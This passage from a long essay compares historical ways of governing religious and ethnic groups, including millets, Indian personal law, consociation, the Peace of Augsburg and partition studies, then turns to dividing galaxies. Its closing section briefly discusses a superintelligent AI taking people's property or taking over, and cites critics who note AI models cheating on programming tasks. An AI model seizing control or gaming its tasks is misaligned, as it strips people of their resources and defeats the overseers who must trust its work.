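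Kymlicka dates this system from 1456 to the First World War, but the historian Benjamin Braude disputed its early history in *Foundation Myths of the Millet System* (1982). Braude argued that the early empire had no uniform policy for non-Muslims, only arrangements that varied by place and period. He considered the story that Sultan Mehmed II founded all three communities after conquering Constantinople largely a later invention, useful to religious leaders who wanted an ancient grant to support their authority. Later historians have corrected parts of Braude's account of the word "millet", but the reference article *Millet System* also credits nineteenth-century reforms with largely creating the system. *The Ottoman Millet System* (2016), by Barkey and Gavrilis, describes ad hoc negotiations with community leaders. The millets are therefore some evidence that rulers can keep diverse subjects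 fairly peaceful by bargaining with each community separately, but poor evidence that a fixed design can last five centuries.

Kymlicka's main argument, which doesn't depend on these dates, is that the system tolerated other religions but not dissenters within them. He calls it "a federation of theocracies". The Muslim authorities punished heresy and conversion from Islam, and Christian and Jewish leaders also restricted their members' freedom of conscience. Kymlicka finds a modern parallel in the United States, where the Pueblo denied housing benefits to members who had become Protestants.

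Kymlicka defends individual liberty because he thinks people should be able to question and revise their aims. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal replies in *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights* (1996) that this imposes one ideal of life on people who do not value it. His objection is a good reason not to make every community raise its members to think independently, but it is a weaker justification for punishing a heretic who already thinks that way.

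In 1856 the Ottoman government declared Muslims and non-Muslims equal, and it pressed the religious communities to adopt more democratic constitutions. Other groups wanted recognition too. Catholics had separated from the Armenian church's control in 1830 and Protestants in 1850, and the Bulgarians got their own Orthodox church in 1870. Districts elsewhere could join the Bulgarian church if two-thirds of their Orthodox inhabitants wanted to. This turned church membership into a contest for territory, and by the early 1900s armed bands in Macedonia were forcing villages to switch churches.

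### Personal law in India

India's British rulers let Hindus and Muslims keep separate family laws, and independent India continued the practice. Its constitution directs the state to work towards a uniform civil code but sets no deadline. In the 1950s Parliament banned polygamy among Hindus and gave Hindu women a right to divorce, but left Muslim law mostly unchanged.

The best-known conflict over Muslim law led to the Supreme Court of India's decision in *Mohd. Ahmed Khan vs. Shah Bano Begum and Ors* (1985). Khan, a lawyer who earned about 60,000 rupees a year, had driven his wife out of their home after 43 years of marriage. She asked for 500 rupees a month under a section of the criminal procedure code that requires people to support close relatives who cannot support themselves. Khan then divorced her by declaration. He argued that Muslim law required him to support her only during *iddat*,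 a waiting period of about three months, and that he had already paid her *mahr*, the sum a husband owes his wife under the marriage contract. A magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month, and a higher court raised this to 179.20 rupees.

The Supreme Court dismissed Khan's appeal. It held that the criminal procedure code protects wives of every religion and overrides personal law if the two conflict. It also found no conflict in this case, because it read the Quran as requiring a husband to provide for a divorced wife. Many Muslims objected to secular judges interpreting their scripture, and the judges' call for a common civil code alarmed them further.

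Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986. Under the Act, a woman who could not support herself after *iddat* had to turn to the relatives who would inherit from her, and then to the board that manages Muslim charitable property. She could still use the ordinary law on maintenance if her former husband agreed, but he had reason to refuse because that law could make him keep paying her.

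The courts later restored most of what the Act had taken away. In *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India* (2001), India's Supreme Court upheld the Act but interpreted it as requiring a husband to make fair provision, during *iddat*, for his former wife's life after it ends. In a 2024 case, the Court accepted the argument that the Act had never barred Muslim women from using the ordinary law.

In 2017 the court also voted three to two to strike down instant triple talaq, in which a husband ended his marriage by saying "talaq" (divorce) three times. Two judges in the majority found the practice arbitrary and the third found it contrary to the Quran, so the result again depended partly on a secular judge's reading of Islam. Parliament made the practice a crime in 2019, with up to three years in prison. Critics point out that imprisoning a husband makes it harder for him to pay maintenance.

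The state of Uttarakhand went further and replaced personal law for most of its residents. JURIST's *India state passes uniform civil code amid criticism from Muslim community* (2024) reports that the code bans polygamy, gives men and women the same divorce process, and requires unmarried couples who live together to register with the state. The registration rule restricts even people who had avoided every kind of marriage law. Verdictum's *Uttarakhand Gets Uniform Civil Code For Marriage, Divorce, Succession & Live-In Relationship* (2024) reports that the code exempts Scheduled Tribes, indigenous groups with special constitutional protection. Critics ask why Muslims may not keep their customs too.

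The code came into force in January 2025. The Bharatiya Janata Party, the Hindu nationalist party that leads the national government, wants similar codes by 2029 in all 21 states that it and its allies govern. Nair (2026) reports in *Central UCC unlikely, 21 states to adopt Uttarakhand model* that the national government will probably leave the drafting to the states. In October 2026 the president approved codes for Gujarat and Assam, which also give sons and daughters equal property rights, according to Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu* (2026). But in November Uttarakhand was still the only state with a fully implemented code, as Thakur (2026) notes in *UCC to be implemented across India, government committed, says Meghwal*.

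Some Muslims are also pressing for change. Outlook India's *Supreme Court Seeks Centre Response on Muslim Polygamy Ban Plea* (2026) describes a petition by the activist Zakia Soman, who asks the court to ban Muslim polygamy and wants Muslim family law codified.

If reform continues state by state, a Muslim woman's rights will depend increasingly on where she lives, as they would in a territorial partition. She might gain more from a state's code than from her community's law, but Muslims are a minority in nearly every state and could not write it themselves.

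### Countries without civil marriage

Indians who dislike their community's marriage law can marry under a civil law, the Special Marriage Act, but Israel and Lebanon, which inherited much of their family law from the Ottoman Empire, have no general civil marriage law. Israel's rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce for Jews, and other religious authorities do so for their own members. Several hundred thousand Israelis, many of them immigrants from the former Soviet Union, cannot marry a Jew in Israel because the rabbinate does not recognize them as Jewish. Many couples marry in Cyprus, and Israel registers the marriage when they return.

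Lebanon has 18 recognized religious communities and 15 separate family laws. It also recognizes civil marriages performed abroad. In 2013 one couple registered a civil marriage inside the country after removing their religion from their official records, but officials later became reluctant to accept such marriages. People who can afford to marry abroad can therefore avoid religious marriage law, an option poorer people lack.

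### Women and joint governance

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar argues in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that group autonomy often disadvantages women. Groups use family law to decide who belongs, and women usually bear and raise the next generation, so groups have a particular interest in controlling whom women marry. Shachar discusses *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), in which Julia Martinez challenged her tribe's rule of accepting as members the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Martinez's children had grown up on the reservation, but they could not vote there or inherit her home. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, mainly to protect the tribe's power to govern itself.

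Being free to leave would not have helped Martinez, who wanted to stay with her family and tribe. Shachar proposes joint governance, in which the state and the group share power over the same dispute. For example, a religious court might decide whether two people are married, while a state court divides their property. Neither may control the whole area of law, and if one fails to help a member, the member can turn to the other at defined points. Shachar expects this to make the state and the group compete for members' loyalty and to give groups a reason to reform.

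In Shah Bano's case, the judges accepted that Khan's declaration had ended the marriage but made him continue supporting her.

Status and money are harder to separate when one spouse can withhold the divorce. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry until her husband grants her a divorce of his own free will. If a state court awards her property worth $300,000, but she would give up $100,000 to be free, he can demand nearly $100,000 for his consent. Israel's rabbinical courts can jail a husband who refuses, but they cannot end the marriage themselves. Since 1983, New York has required a spouse who seeks a civil divorce to remove any religious barrier they can to the other's remarriage, but this helps a wife only when her husband is the one seeking the civil divorce.

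Competition could also make a group stricter. If its most liberal members take their disputes to state courts, its leaders will hear mostly from conservatives, much as Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers.

### Nations without territory

Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, two Austrian socialists, wanted to apply the same principle to nationality. Germans, Czechs, Poles and others lived intermixed in the Austrian half of the Habsburg Empire, so any border would have left minorities on both sides. In *State and Nation* (1899), Renner proposed treating nationality more like religion. Adults would declare their nationality, wherever they lived. Each nation would elect a council to tax its members and run their schools and cultural institutions. Territorial governments would handle matters such as policing and the economy. Bauer developed the idea in *The Question of Nationalities and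 Social Democracy* (1907).

Critics on the left thought separate institutions would divide workers and preserve national differences that might otherwise fade. The plan also left many disputes unsettled. A Czech and a German can send their children to different schools, but someone still has to decide which language the railway uses and where to build a factory.

Estonia adopted a version of this plan in its 1925 law on cultural autonomy. Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority with more than 3,000 members could form a cultural council once enough of their adults had joined a national register. People joined voluntarily and could leave later. Each council ran its group's schools and libraries, received public funding and could tax its members.

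Estonia's Germans set up a cultural council in 1925 and its Jews did so in 1926. Both groups were too small and scattered to govern a territory. The Russians and Swedes were each mostly concentrated in a few districts, where they could use ordinary local government. The councils worked well enough that other European minorities admired them, but the Soviet takeover ended them in 1940, after 15 years. Estonia had taken most of the German nobles' estates in its 1919 land reform, and the councils could not return them because the law covered only culture.

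### Consociation

Groups that run their own schools still have to share a government. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart described one way to share one, which he called consociation. Leaders of all the main groups govern together in a grand coalition. Each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Groups receive government posts and public money roughly in proportion to their size, and each runs its own affairs, whether or not it has a territory.

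| | Shared posts | How a group can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister | Three-quarters of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill |
| Lebanon | A Maronite Christian president, a Sunni prime minister and a Shia speaker of parliament | More than a third of the cabinet can block major decisions |
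| Northern Ireland | Two equal first ministers, in practice one unionist and one nationalist | Important votes need support from both unionists and nationalists |
| Bosnia | A presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb | Each of these peoples can invoke its vital interests |

Belgium has stayed peaceful, although its politicians took 541 days to form a government after the 2010 election. It is also rich and had no civil war to recover from. Lebanon shared power from 1943 and still fought a civil war from 1975 to 1990. Its quotas, based on a 1932 census, gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, and nobody updated them as the Muslim share of the population grew. Palestinian fighters and neighbouring states also contributed to the war, so Lebanon's experience does not show what power-sharing would have achieved in a safer region. The peace agreement gave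 Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, and the country has still not held another official census.

The 1998 agreement in Northern Ireland largely ended a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people. But the devolved government set up under the agreement has collapsed several times, including from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024, because either side can bring it down by walking out.

Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. The most lenient test for important decisions requires 60% of all votes, including at least 40% of each of the two main groups. After the 2022 election there were 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. A proposal backed by every nationalist, every other and 14 unionists would have 67 of the 90 votes but still fail, because it would need 15 unionists.

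Bosnia's rules are harsher on people outside the main groups. The constitution that ended the war in 1995 reserves the presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for either. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The judges accepted that the rules had helped end a brutal war, but thought Bosnia could now share power without excluding everyone else. Judge Bonello dissented because he believed that the danger of war had not passed and that the court should not put the peace at risk. Fifteen years after the ruling, Bosnia had not changed the rules. A Serb who lives outside the Serb half of the country cannot run for the presidency either, because each seat is tied to a territory as well as a people.

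### Does sharing power keep the peace?

Four countries are too few to settle this. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared more kinds of power, including control of political office, the army, territory and the economy.

Later studies suggest that some kinds of power-sharing do more to preserve peace than others. Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, studied whether the parties to 83 peace agreements kept their promises. Peace was more likely to last when they carried out military or territorial provisions, but sharing cabinet posts made no clear difference. They argue that almost anyone will accept a ministry, but merging two armies requires sacrifices that only people who mean to keep the peace will make. Gates and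 colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found the best evidence that peace is helped by limits on what rulers may do to ordinary people, such as independent courts and religious freedom.

These comparisons could mislead, because negotiators choose where to use power-sharing. Suppose there are 100 bitter wars and 100 milder ones, and power-sharing cuts the risk of renewed war from 60% to 40% after the bitter wars and from 20% to 10% after the milder ones. If negotiators use it after 80 of the bitter wars and 20 of the milder ones, war returns in 34% of the cases with power-sharing and 28% of those without. Power-sharing would look harmful even though it lowered the risk after both kinds of war. It could also look more helpful than it is, if enemies share power only when they are already tired of fighting.

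In *Who Inherits the State?*, Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016) tried to avoid this problem by studying former colonies. French rule favoured groups near the coast more than British rule did, so a group's access to power at independence depended partly on geography and on which empire had ruled it. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of including a group in government, and found that inclusion reduced conflict by more than ordinary comparisons suggested. However, a group can be included without being guaranteed a post. In *Power Sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace*, Bormann and colleagues (2019) found that formal rules prevent conflict mostly by getting groups to share power in practice, so rules that leaders ignore probably do little.

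### Do guaranteed shares freeze identities?

The political scientist Donald Horowitz argues that consociation rewards politicians for appealing only to their own group. A Serb candidate who needs only Serb votes gains little by pleasing Croats. Horowitz prefers voting systems in which candidates need some support from other groups to win. Such systems may encourage moderation, but a small group could still lose every election that matters to it.

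John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, who defend consociation, reply that it doesn't require naming the groups in advance. A constitution can give posts to whichever parties win enough votes, so that new groups can form and old ones can shrink. Similarly, the Dutch- and French-speaking communities in Brussels both run schools, and parents can choose either kind without registering as members of a group.

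Group identities have weakened under some of these arrangements. Catholics, Protestants and socialists in the Netherlands once had their own schools, newspapers, unions and broadcasters, and the country was Lijphart's original example of successful power-sharing. From the 1960s many people stopped caring about these divisions, and no law made them stay in their group. In Northern Ireland, the cross-community Alliance Party grew from 6 of 108 seats in 1998 to 17 of 90 in 2022, even though its Assembly members' votes count for less on important decisions. Lebanon's peace agreement commits the country to eventually abolishing religious quotas in politics, but the politicians who would have to abolish the quotas owe their posts to them.

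## What happened when territory was divided by religion or ethnicity

Rulers and peacemakers have also tried giving rival groups separate territories instead of having them share power in one state. These divisions are the closest historical parallel to a partition by values, although most people living in the territories had no say in them.

### The Peace of Augsburg

In the sixteenth century, the Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred principalities and cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. After the Reformation, Catholic and Lutheran princes fought over religion until they made peace at Augsburg in 1555. Each prince could choose either faith for his lands and promised not to attack others over their choice. Lawyers later summed up the rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, or "whose realm, his religion".

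This freedom belonged to rulers. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, princes could make their subjects accept the official religion or emigrate. The article on emigration, reproduced in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, let families leave together and sell their property, but they had to pay compensation for serfdom and taxes. This was an early legal right to leave, but it was of little use to serfs who couldn't pay.

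The princes expected Christians to reunite eventually and meant the peace to last only until then. It lasted 63 years, and its gaps became more dangerous over time.

One gap was that the peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans. In the 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, adopted Calvinism, and several other rulers followed. They claimed that the peace covered them because they adhered to the Lutheran statement of faith. Other princes mostly put up with this, but the Calvinists' legal position remained doubtful.

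Church lands caused more trouble, because bishops and abbots ruled large territories. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Augsburg, Peace of* (2024) describes the "ecclesiastic reservation", under which clergy who became Protestant after 1552 lost their offices and incomes. Lutherans never accepted this rule. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

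In some self-governing cities, Catholics and Lutherans lived side by side, and the peace required these cities to keep allowing both faiths. In 1606 Lutherans in Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city, and the Duke of Bavaria occupied it and began making it Catholic. Alarmed Protestant princes formed a military alliance in 1608, and Catholic princes formed their own a year later.

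War began in 1618 in Bohemia, where Protestant nobles threw two of the king's governors out of a window in Prague Castle after a dispute over Protestant churches. The rebels later gave the crown to the Calvinist ruler of the Palatinate, which helped spread the war into Germany. In 1629 the emperor ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. Denmark, Sweden and France joined the war. By 1648 the Empire had lost perhaps 15% to 40% of its population, mostly to disease and hunger.

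Historians disagree about how far the Peace of Augsburg was to blame for the Thirty Years' War. The legal historian Martin Heckel emphasized that its negotiators had covered up disagreements with wording that each side could read in its own way, which worked only while both sides wanted to avoid a fight. Peter Wilson argues in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) that the war was neither inevitable nor mainly about religion, and gives more weight to disputes over the Empire's constitution and the Habsburg dynasty's power. Bohemia had its own guarantee of religious freedom, so the revolt there was not a direct result of the Peace. But the Peace had left the Empire with two armed alliances and no court that both trusted, which made a local revolt much harder to contain.

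### What changed in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia restored the Augsburg settlement and extended it to Calvinists. It also made 1624 the base year for church property and rights of worship, a compromise between Protestants who wanted 1618 and Catholics who wanted a date after their victories of the 1620s. In most of the Empire, each church kept the property it had held at the start of 1624, and people kept the rights of worship they had held during that year. Princes could still convert, but they could no longer make their subjects follow. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to gain the Polish throne, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

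People whose faith had no rights in 1624 also got some protection. A ruler who tolerated them had to let them worship at home and send their children to schools elsewhere. If he ordered them to leave, he had to give them at least three years. When the Empire's assembly discussed religion, Catholics and Protestants met separately, and neither side could outvote the other. In Augsburg and three other cities, the two faiths shared public offices equally.

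These protections did not apply in most of the Habsburgs' own lands, and they covered only three churches. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants and gave those without land only eight days to leave. The base year also made change difficult, since a town whose people converted in 1700 still had the official religion of 1624. Even so, German History in Documents and Images dates the end of this system to 1803, so it lasted much longer than the arrangement that let each prince choose his territory's religion.

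### Does separation remove the fear that causes wars?

After the wars in Bosnia and Rwanda in the 1990s, some political scientists argued that people who had been killing one another should live apart. Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known case for this in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996). He argued that, whatever started it, an ethnic civil war can end in a stable peace only if each group lives in a separate area it can defend.

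The argument relies on the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself look like preparations for an attack. Suppose two groups each value peace at 100, winning a war at 80 and losing one at 0. They live in mixed towns, where whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, so attacking first is worth 56 on average and being attacked first is worth 24. Both groups prefer peace, but either will do better by attacking first if it thinks the other is more than about 58% likely to attack.

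Now suppose the groups live on opposite sides of a mountain range, where the attacker wins only 40% of the time. Attacking is worth 32 and being attacked is worth 48. Neither group gains by striking first, even if it is certain that the other will attack.

Kaufmann thought power-sharing could not solve this problem after a war, because atrocities harden ethnic identities and people cannot easily hide which group they belong to. In *When All Else Fails* (1998), he recommended separation only in extreme cases, as the lesser of two evils.

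Such wars also have causes other than fear. Some leaders want their neighbours' land, and a new border doesn't change that. Other countries can also restart a war between groups that are living near each other peacefully. In Cyprus, fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots had almost stopped by 1968, although many still lived close together. War returned in 1974 because army officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey responded by invading.

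It is also unclear why the argument should apply only to ethnic groups. Villagers in the Greek civil war of the 1940s knew which of their neighbours were communists, so they too could fear those neighbours.

### Three attempts to test the theory

Sambanis, in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000), compared the aftermath of civil wars that ended with and without partition. Chapman and Roeder, in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007), reworked the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, in *What's in a Line?* (2009), examined why the results differed and ran a new test.

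| Study | Civil wars | Partitions | Main measure of failure | Did partition help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambanis | 125 | 21, including unrecognized ones | Return to war | No clear effect |
| Chapman and Roeder | 72, classed as nationalist | 7, all creating recognized states | Any renewed violence between the same parties | Yes |
| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl | 145 | 12 on a strict count, 22 on a loose one | Return to war, including war with new groups | No clear effect |

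Sambanis found that war returned within two years in 5 of the 21 cases with partition (24%) and 27 of the 104 without (26%). The second figure includes eight wars that had never stopped; without them, it is 19 of 96, or 20%. Partition also made no clear difference to whether war returned when he controlled for factors such as the number of casualties and how the war had ended.

Chapman and Roeder objected that Sambanis had combined very different arrangements. They distinguished full independence from unrecognized separation along ceasefire lines and from self-government within one state. Violence returned within two years in 14% of cases with full independence, 50% with unrecognized separation, 63% in a unified state and 67% with regional autonomy. They explain that independence leaves the two sides with few decisions to make together, whereas under autonomy regional leaders have their own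 government but still argue with the centre over who is in charge.

The 14% is one failure in seven cases, so classifying a single war differently can change the result. Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, and Serbs in its Krajina region then fought to leave Croatia until 1995. Chapman and Roeder date the partition to 1995, so they count the Krajina war as a failure of unrecognized separation and the peace after it as a success for partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date the partition to 1991, because other countries began recognizing Croatia that December. Partition then fails in two of seven cases, or 29%, and its estimated effect on peace falls by 44%.

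Two other choices also affect the result. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl counted only a return to full-scale war as failure, the estimated benefit of partition fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. They also concluded that only 39 of the 72 wars were really about nationalism. The others included a communist rebellion in Burma and the Algerian war of the 1990s. When they analyzed only the 39, the benefit was again not significant. But a result can lose significance just because there are fewer cases, so this does not show that partition failed to help.

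Their own definitions are also debatable. They count a war against a new group as a return to war because partition can create new minorities with new grievances. That is reasonable for judging whether a country is safer, but less so for judging whether partition settled the original quarrel. When they compared partitioned countries with otherwise similar ones, countries with strict partitions were about 33 percentage points less likely to stay at peace, although the difference could have been due to chance.

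Separating groups might prevent further violence only when the separation is nearly complete. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, measured how fully each partition had separated the groups and found that where separation was complete, neither war nor lesser violence recurred for at least five years. But such cases are few, and they may have stayed peaceful for other reasons. For example, Turkey's army protects northern Cyprus, and India lies between Pakistan and Bangladesh.

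Partition may also encourage wars elsewhere. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, argues that if powerful countries grant independence once a conflict becomes violent enough, leaders who want a state have a reason to make it violent. Rebels in Kosovo may have started fighting partly because Bosnia and Croatia had won recognition. If so, comparing what happens after each war would miss one of the main harms of partition. But the evidence that one country's partition causes wars in others is still limited.

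These studies give little reason to expect that a new border will prevent another war, but there have been too few partitions to rule out a large benefit in some circumstances.

### India in 1947

Most of these comparisons begin when a war ends, so they leave out people who die during the division. In Chapman and Roeder's data, the partition of India counts as a success because violence did not resume within two years of 1948. By 1948, partition had caused one of the largest forced migrations in history.

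Britain announced in June 1947 that it would divide its Indian empire into a mainly Hindu India and a mainly Muslim Pakistan. Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, had about five weeks to draw the borders through Punjab and Bengal. He mostly followed the religious majority in each district. But if a district is 55% Muslim and 45% Hindu and Sikh, at least 45% of its people will be on the wrong side of the border whichever country gets it.

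Officials published the borders on August 17, two days after India became independent. Militias attacked villages and refugee trains, especially in Punjab, where almost all Muslims fled west and almost all Hindus and Sikhs fled east. Estimates range from about 200,000 to 2 million people killed and from about 12 million to 20 million displaced. Men abducted perhaps 75,000 women.

The border did not cause all of these deaths. Thousands had died in riots in Calcutta in August 1946, before anyone had agreed to a partition, and nobody knows how many would have died if India had stayed united. Supporters of separation can plausibly argue that a slower division, with troops protecting the refugees, would have saved many lives. But Britain was in a hurry to leave, and governments that are losing control of a country can rarely organize a safe exchange of millions of people.

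Separation was also far from complete. About 35 million Muslims still lived in India in 1951, roughly a tenth of its population. India and Pakistan fought several wars, and East Pakistan broke away as Bangladesh in 1971 after a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also link partition to later revolts in north-eastern India, where refugees from East Pakistan settled on tribal peoples' land.

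### Dividing land that nobody lives on

Dividing uninhabited galaxies would not force anyone from their home or leave anyone on the wrong side of a border. People could agree on the division before any fighting, so they would have no recent atrocities to fear or avenge. The deaths of 1947 are therefore a reason not to draw borders through mixed populations, but not a reason to leave empty space undivided. The main tests of partition are also weak evidence about space, because every case in them starts with a civil war. Chapman and Roeder also compared states created between 1955 and 2002 that were at peace when they became independent. Ethnic violence later broke out in 20% of those created by partition and 22% of the others, but all of these states had inhabitants from the start.

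The history of the Holy Roman Empire is more relevant, because many of its problems came from people changing their minds. Even if a territory is empty when its owner receives it, people may later settle there, and the owner may adopt new values. A base year would stop the owner from imposing those values on the residents. But it would also tie the territory to its founders' values, even if all the residents had since found better ones. A partition could instead let a large majority of residents change the rules, while protecting those who disagreed.

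Ruling a territory can also bring power over people outside it. The Archbishop of Cologne's conversion alarmed Catholics far away partly because his office gave him a vote for the next emperor. If votes in a common government belonged to people instead of territories, outsiders would have less reason to care who ruled each territory. Rules for dividing territory would also need to cover beliefs that arise later, unlike the Peace of Augsburg, which excluded Calvinists.

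Fearon's warning applies to space as well, because dividing it by bargaining power would also reward people for being dangerous.

Governments have sometimes divided land before they knew what was there. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line down the Atlantic. Spain would get newly found lands to the west of it, and Portugal those to the east. The agreement helped them avoid fighting each other over the Americas for a long time, although Portuguese settlers in Brazil eventually went far beyond the line. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the agreement and ignored it. Neither Spain nor Portugal had consulted the tens of millions of people who already lived in the Americas.

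## Enforcing the division over long distances and times

Spain and Portugal could not make other countries respect their line down the Atlantic, and owners of galaxies would have the same problem over much greater distances. The owners might also have to rely on AI systems more powerful than any government.

### Would anyone honour the titles?

One sceptical argument starts from the idea that property depends on power. The deed to a house matters only because courts and police will enforce it. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold but could not stop the Spanish from taking it. A superintelligent AI would have a far larger advantage over people than the Spanish had over the Aztecs, so the sceptic sees no reason for it to leave people any galaxies. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably persuade owners to sign their property away. Several superintelligent AIs might recognize one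 another's property, as countries do, without recognizing anybody else's. The sceptic doubts that even a benevolent AI would preserve existing property rights, because it would have no reason to keep the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, accepts that people will own nothing if AI systems end up with hostile aims. But he thinks they may instead follow their specification, a company's written account of how its AI should behave. The specification would probably require them to serve users well and obey the law. An executive who wanted to make the AI personally loyal would have to get past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. If nobody managed that, existing governments and owners would have superintelligent advice on how to get through the transition, and property might survive because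 nobody had the time or power to abolish it.

Critics reply that a whole company could turn its AI against everyone else without any internal conspiracy. They also point out that AI models already break their specifications, for instance by cheating on programming tasks.

The comparison with the Aztecs shows that a legal title does not protect property from a stronger party that wants it, but what an AI will want depends on how people build it. Alexander's reply gives some reason to expect existing property to survive, but less reason to expect a new division to be enforced, because an AI that obeys the law will uphold equal shares of the galaxies only if governments have passed a law creating them. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an account of a 2025 meeting about the world after human-level AI, describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights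 hold".

### Is it cheaper to attack or to defend?

If several groups survive the transition, each with its own powerful AI, their borders will be more stable when defending a territory takes fewer resources than conquering it.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of this question. Millidge imagines a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, roughly the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each side can use the energy of every star in its galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows.

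The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser that would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The defender would have no warning, since nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after 5 million years, but a habitat that keeps changing course at random could be almost anywhere.

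Missiles could steer towards a moving target, but if they travelled at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the defender could see their launch more than 250,000 years before they arrived. The defender would only have to push each missile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching one. An invasion fleet would need to slow down at its destination, and the defender could see its exhaust for thousands of years.

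Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender has the advantage, so whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. One exception is a young civilization that still lives around a few stars or planets, as humanity does. Another is an attacker who wants to destroy the other side whatever the cost.

The advantage is smaller between neighbours in the same galaxy. Suppose a habitat can change its speed by one kilometre per second. Over 5 million years, that could put it 17 light years from where an attacker in another galaxy expects it to be. An attacker four light years away would have information only eight years old. In that time, the habitat could move about 250 million kilometres from its expected position, less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

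Defence can also reduce what owners get from their resources. Millidge's safest civilization takes its stars apart and shares out the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. If large structures around stars would use the energy more efficiently, this safety means giving up some output. Daniel could not defend his stars this way, because a star he leaves wild stays on a predictable path. Some military strategists also expect war in space to favour whoever attacks first, though nobody has fought a war that could settle the question.

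### Races for unclaimed stars

Strong defences protect territory somebody already holds, but they also make arriving first more valuable. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens if nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars. In the model, settlers have varied values, each colony chooses its own strategy, and the process continues for a very long time.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 probes and ten survive to found new colonies. Some of its descendants could build faster probes and pull ahead, even if only one in 1,000 then survived. Settlers can keep accepting heavier losses for more speed until each colony founds, on average, one new colony. Hanson therefore expects the fastest settlers to dominate the frontier, regardless of what else they might have done with the stars they passed through.

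This process needs many generations to have much effect. If wasteful settlers gain 10% on everyone else each generation, they will be 21% ahead after two generations, but nearly 14,000 times ahead after a hundred. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson assumed short journeys, whereas long-range settlement would involve few generations and limited resources. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument by Armstrong and Sandberg that one solar system could supply a probe for every reachable galaxy.

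Hanson (2008) wrote that how settlers treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Most people in a wasteful race would be better off if everyone slowed down, so they have a reason to agree on limits.

Some settlers might not want limits. In "Can Goodness Compete?", a talk at the 2025 workshop, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers "locusts", who want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. Ruth could keep up with most rivals by copying how they expand. If a rival wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, she could settle just as quickly and create her happy lives afterwards. But if locusts burned a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, copying them would leave her nothing to use. She could not bargain with them either, because slowing down is what they least want. Daniel would be even further behind, since he would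 not burn stars at all.

People with good values might have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or taking time to reflect before setting out. Carlsmith allows that a universe of locusts might contain some good things. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and fight rivals, and perhaps that would make them conscious. But he thinks the best futures probably require limits on such competition. Those limits also worry him, because anyone powerful enough to stop locusts from growing could also stop everyone else.

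Enforceable titles would prevent locusts from seizing other people's stars. But locusts could still save everything they earned and buy more stars, so a division that let owners sell freely would slow the locusts' growth without necessarily ending it.

### Dangers from inside a territory

An owner could also endanger everyone else without invading anyone. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists disasters that might destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter in its path. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it.

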